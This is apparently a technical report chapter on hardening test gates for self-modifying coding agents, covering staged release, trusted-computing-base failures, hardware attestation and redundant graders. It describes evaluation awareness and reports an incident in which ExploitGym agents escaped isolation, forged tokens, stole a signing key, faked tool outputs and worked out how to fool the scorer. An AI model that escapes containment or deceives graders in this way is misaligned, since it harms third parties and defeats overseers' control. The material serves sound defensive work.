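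The language model may also recognize that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. An invented company, an unusually tidy repository or a missing network connection may be enough of a clue. The model might then work more carefully than it would for a real user, or take risks because nothing real is at stake. The gate's results cannot show how often this happens, since they all come from tests. Reading the candidate's code may not help either, because the difference in behaviour can come entirely from the model rather than the harness.

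Isolation makes this problem harder, because a clean machine with no network does not look like an ordinary workplace. Besides running the admitted version on the tested image, operators can reduce the difference by sending its model calls through the same relay as in the tests. They can also use copies of real jobs, with private data removed, as hidden tests. Some differences will remain, because deleting real files or sending real messages during a test would cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

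The work may change too. Users who find that a new version handles small repairs well may start to give it larger ones. Sengupta's deduction addresses this kind of shift, but it requires a reliable estimate of how much the new version will change the work it is given, and operators have little evidence for that before release.

### Release in stages

A staged release provides some of that evidence. The operators first give the new version a small share of the real work, then increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the new version fails badly in one job out of 100. If it handles 500 of the next 10,000 jobs, the operators can expect about five such failures instead of 100, and they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

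If no failure occurs, the operators can use the formula from the Discovery Certification Protocol to put an upper limit on the failure rate. At 99% confidence, they need 90 jobs without a failure to conclude that the rate is below 5%, 459 for 1%, and about 4,600 for 0.1%. These figures assume that the jobs are independent and typical of later work, and that somebody would notice a failure, since a job whose files disappeared unnoticed would count as a success.

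Operators can also assign jobs at random to the old and new versions, which rules out the possibility that one version did worse because it received harder jobs. If the new version was 5 points better in the tests but no better in real work, it may have recognized the tests, or the tests may not resemble the work. The comparison takes time, because it needs about 800 jobs per version to distinguish a 5-point difference clearly from noise.

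During these stages, the operators should rely on records from outside the agent and keep the previous version ready to restore. Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, because code can be written to run only after a certain date and the provider can change the model.

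## What if the trusted side is compromised?

An attacker who controls part of the trusted side can get a bad version admitted with a valid signature, and an ordinary fault there can have the same effect. Isolation and signing take the agent out of the trusted computing base, but everything that replaces it can also fail. Operators can use hardware attestation to check the grader, or repeat the tests on independent systems. Each measure makes some failures harmless but adds something else that operators must trust.

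### What the guarantee depends on

In the 500-task example, the trusted computing base has eight parts. The last column lists checks the operators would have to do themselves, because the gate doesn't perform them.

| Part | What its failure allows | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the runner | The candidate reads the answers or changes the grader | A rerun on a separate system |
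| Clean image | Solutions or altered libraries in the image raise scores | Rebuilding the image and comparing digests |
| Tests and expected answers | A candidate with leaked answers passes without doing the work | Fresh tasks |
| Grader | It counts wrong outputs as correct | A second grader that judges the stored outputs |
| Signer and its key | A false pass gets a valid signature | Comparing signed statements with the grader's records |
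| Gate and its settings | Any version takes over, signed or not | Comparing the running files with the signed digests |
| Model provider | The admitted version runs on a different model | Repeating a fixed set of tasks |
| Administrators | Any of the above | A second person, and records outside their control |

The failure of almost any one part would defeat the gate. If eight parts each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failing would be 1 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7%.

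The grader needs particular care because every task has its own grading code. SplitBench lets this code import only modules that compute, but Houlamy and colleagues intend this restriction to catch mistakes by the code's author, not to contain a hostile one.

### Genuine signatures on malicious software

In the attack on SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020, the company signed an update that contained the attackers' code. The attackers had changed the product during the build, so a review of the stored source code would have found nothing. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The same kind of attack on a test gate could alter the grader during its build, so that the program that runs differs from the source code two people approved.

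Malicious software can carry valid provenance attestations. In December 2024, attackers got malicious code into two releases of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for image recognition, through a cache that the project's release workflow used. That workflow built and published both releases, so they carried valid attestations that correctly named the repository and the workflow. The attackers later used a stolen access token to publish two more releases, which had no attestations. A gate that required valid provenance would have blocked only the second pair.

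Investigators could still use the records to trace the first two releases to the workflow that built them. Signed test results can help in the same way after a bad version gets through, as long as the operators keep the statements and the grader's records.

### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in given programs. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a flag, a piece of data hidden in the system it had to break into.

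According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents worked in separate containers without direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal package service. They used this service as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

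These agents did not rewrite their own harness, but they pursued a score, as a self-modifying agent does. Impossible tasks gave them another reason to attack the grader. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing unsolvable tasks from a suite therefore removes that reason.

The isolation failed at a service that the agents had permission to use. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a list of allowed network destinations would not have prevented the messages or the escape, because both went through an allowed destination. A runner does not need such a service if its clean image already contains the necessary packages.

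Signatures failed in two ways. In late June, an agent sent the package service a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and the service returned a new token with a valid signature. A signer must therefore check what it receives before signing. Agents that ran code inside the service also read its signing key and used it to forge tokens that the service accepted. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found this key among files that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

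Agents also replaced a trusted test image in the service's cache with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement. A gate that requires the digest of the approved image would reject results from such a replacement if a trusted component measures the image that actually starts.

By 19 July the agents had administrator rights over a cluster of machines and had obtained tokens for the services that manage OpenAI's secrets, cloud identities and continuous integration. They might have been able to reach a grader and a signer that ran under the same cloud identities, and this risk makes a separate cloud account worth the trouble.

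People had chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and fixed the flaws it had found. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the next escape began a day later.

Even a sound grader and signer would have passed some of the cheats. Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could compute the right flag for any task. METR understands that OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so submitting a computed one would have worked. Most agents did not do so because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts. The flags depended on a starting value that was apparently still set to its default. A secret value for each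 run, like the one SplitBench uses for random test inputs, would have made the flags much harder to predict.

The two accounts differ on how far the agents corrupted their records. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found false tool outputs in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the cases it saw were small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that they did not see agents successfully edit the original record afterwards. The accounts can both be true if the agents made the tools return false outputs and the log accurately stored them. The removed markers involved the same weakness, because the checker relied on a record that the agent's own code produced.

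METR's review mainly covers 7 to 13 July. It leaves out the effectiveness of safeguards and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the account of the stolen key and the replaced image comes from OpenAI alone. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, so that one flaw should no longer be enough for code to escape. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's usual product harness and instructions also reduced attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But a self-modifying agent can rewrite its harness and instructions, so operators can't count on that protection.

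### Hardware that vouches for the grader

Some AMD and Intel processors can run a virtual machine whose memory they encrypt. The host's operating system and its administrators can't read that memory or change it unnoticed. Such a protected environment is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave for short. The processor can also sign a report on what it loaded there, which is known as hardware attestation. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, use this to produce evidence of how a program was built. The same steps could produce evidence of a verdict:

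1. As the enclave starts, the processor measures each component it loads, such as the firmware, the operating system and the grader. It combines their digests into one value.
2. The grader receives the gate's one-time number, judges the candidate's outputs and writes the statement.
3. The grader passes the statement's digest and the one-time number to the processor.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the digest and the number. The signing key stays inside the chip, and a chain of certificates links it to the manufacturer.
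5. The gate checks the signature and the certificates. It then compares the measurement with a list of approved ones, checks the number and recomputes the statement's digest.

The value in step 1 changes with each component:

new measurement = digest(old measurement, digest of the component)

The final value therefore depends on every byte the processor loaded and the order in which it loaded them. If an administrator replaced the grader with a program that always returns "pass", the measurement would no longer match and the gate would reject the verdict.

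No program in the enclave holds the signing key, so an intruder cannot copy it as the agents did at OpenAI. But the measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running grader could get a false result signed under the correct measurement. The candidate must therefore run somewhere else. Kettle runs a project's build code in the same virtual machine as the component that observes it, but Arko and Asad plan to add a sandbox between the two.

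The gate also needs the correct measurement for the approved grader. Arko and Asad publish source code that builds to an identical system image every time, so anyone can rebuild the image and compare its measurement. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an alternative for private code. A trusted build program running in an enclave issues a signed report that links the digests of the source code and build settings to the measurement of the finished program. The build program must be open to inspection, or the same problem arises for it.

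*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a verdict instead of a build. A language model in an enclave scores grant applications. The enclave creates a new signing key for each session, and the processor's report certifies that key. The enclave then uses the key to sign a bundle containing digests of the application and the output, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and a timestamp. The funding agency publishes the approved measurements in advance, so it can't change the rules after seeing a result. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep that list, because an agency that maintains it has a conflict of interest. A company that wants outsiders to believe its agent's test results has the same conflict if it keeps its own list.

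With attestation, the operators have to trust the chip's manufacturer and firmware instead of the host machine, the cloud provider's staff and the storage of the signing key. Arko and Asad list firmware flaws and information leaks through shared hardware among the remaining risks. The host can also refuse to run the enclave. Several attacks published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a machine can defeat such protections. An agent has no such access, but a dishonest data-centre employee might. Attestation also doesn't improve a bad test, because it shows only that the approved grader produced the verdict.

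### What attestation costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a language model and its safety tests inside an enclave. The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They ran a compressed version of the model in the enclave and on an ordinary CPU, and the full version on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Plain processor | GPU |
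|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the plain processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the gap between the enclave and the GPU comes from running the model without a GPU. The overhead of 21.7 that Schnabl and colleagues report for GPUs compares the GPU with the plain processor, not with the enclave. They expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves, but have not tested this. Neither Bicakci nor Arko and Asad give measurements for their designs.

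Most gates don't need to run a language model in an enclave, because the grader only compares outputs with expected answers and can run there on its own. With this setup, though, a provider could still quietly replace the model after the test. If the model also runs in an enclave, the report can include the digest of its weights, so the provider could not replace it unnoticed. Operators who call a commercial model would need the provider to offer this.

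### Running the tests on several systems

Operators can avoid relying on any one machine by running the tests on several. Suppose three runners test the candidate and the gate follows the majority. If each runner has an independent probability p = 0.01 of being under an attacker's control, the attacker controls at least two with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single runner.

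Most of this benefit disappears if the runners share a weak point. If there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in shared software gives an attacker control of all three, the risk of a false majority rises to about 0.53%. The containers at OpenAI were separate, but the shared package service connected them. To be independent, runners need different system images, different administrators and preferably different cloud providers.

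Checking a result by repeating the computation works best when the output is the same every time. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) notes that checking a build by rebuilding requires all the original tools, a deterministic process and about as much computing power as the original build. Even compilers are often not deterministic, because they store timestamps or process files in a varying order.

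Two honest runs of a language-model agent that solves 240 tasks on average would typically differ by about 16 tasks. A false score of 300 would stand out beside an honest 240, but a false 275 would not, because honest runs differ by 35 or more about 3% of the time. Requiring all three runs to pass would make a false result extremely unlikely, but a version that really solves 55% of the tasks would then pass only about one time in seven. The median score is a better choice, because a single false score can't move it outside the range between the two honest scores.

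Repeating only the grading takes much less compute than running the candidate again. SplitBench stores the outputs of every case, and its grading code always gives the same verdict on the same outputs, so a second grader under another administrator can reproduce the count exactly. This exposes a corrupted first grader, but not a runner that returned another version's outputs.

Every additional grader holds another copy of the expected answers. If each of three graders has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 3%. Schnabl and colleagues describe the same trade-off for enclaves from different manufacturers. People can choose which manufacturer's report to believe, but one broken enclave is enough to expose the secrets.

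### Proofs instead of trusted machines

With a zero-knowledge proof, no one would need to trust the machine or its manufacturer. Whoever runs a computation also produces a mathematical proof that a certain program gave a certain output. Anyone can check this proof without repeating the computation or seeing its secret inputs. A grader could prove that 240 of the outputs match the expected answers without revealing any of those answers.

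Producing such a proof takes far more work than the computation itself. Schnabl and colleagues say proofs for machine-learning models are orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. Bicakci considers them to require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters, and coding agents call such models many times on every task.

A proof of the grader's comparison alone should be practical, because comparing 500 outputs takes little computation. But it would show only that the grader counted correctly. To show that the outputs came from this candidate, the proof would have to cover the whole run, including every call to the model. For now, repeating the grading on a second machine gives operators most of the benefit with a tiny fraction of the computation.

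### When the evaluator uses the agent's tools

Hardware attestation and repeated runs both start from a program that people have decided to trust. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" showed how hard that decision is. It described a compiler, which turns source code into an executable program, with two hidden additions. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both additions again. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code so that anyone reading it would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the old one would still contain them.

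A self-modifying coding agent can end up in the compiler's position without any such plan, because it writes software and the people who run the tests need software. Suppose the agent writes a fast library for comparing texts and the operators install it in the grader. The library has a bug that makes it treat an empty text as equal to any other. A later version of the agent solves 240 tasks and returns nothing on 60 others, so the grader counts 300 as solved. The signer signs this result, and the gate admits the version. From then on, the loop favours versions that return nothing when a task is hard.

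The usual safeguards would miss this. The agent never had access to the grader, and the library was not part of any candidate. An enclave would correctly report that it was running the approved grader, including the library. Three runners with the same library would all report 300.

The simplest remedy is to keep the agent's software, and anything built with it, out of the trusted side. Where that is impractical, operators can have two people review the agent's tool, as they would a proposed change to the tests. They can also compare the tool's results with those of an unrelated tool on the same data. David A. Wheeler developed a stricter version of this comparison for compilers. He compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code and the process is deterministic,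 the final program is byte-for-byte identical to the suspect compiler.

Keeping an agent's work out of the grader may not be enough if the same model produced both. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and reviewed the grading code for SplitBench's converted tasks, so the grader may share the blind spots of an agent built on that model. Operators who test such an agent should have people, or at least an unrelated model, check the grading code.
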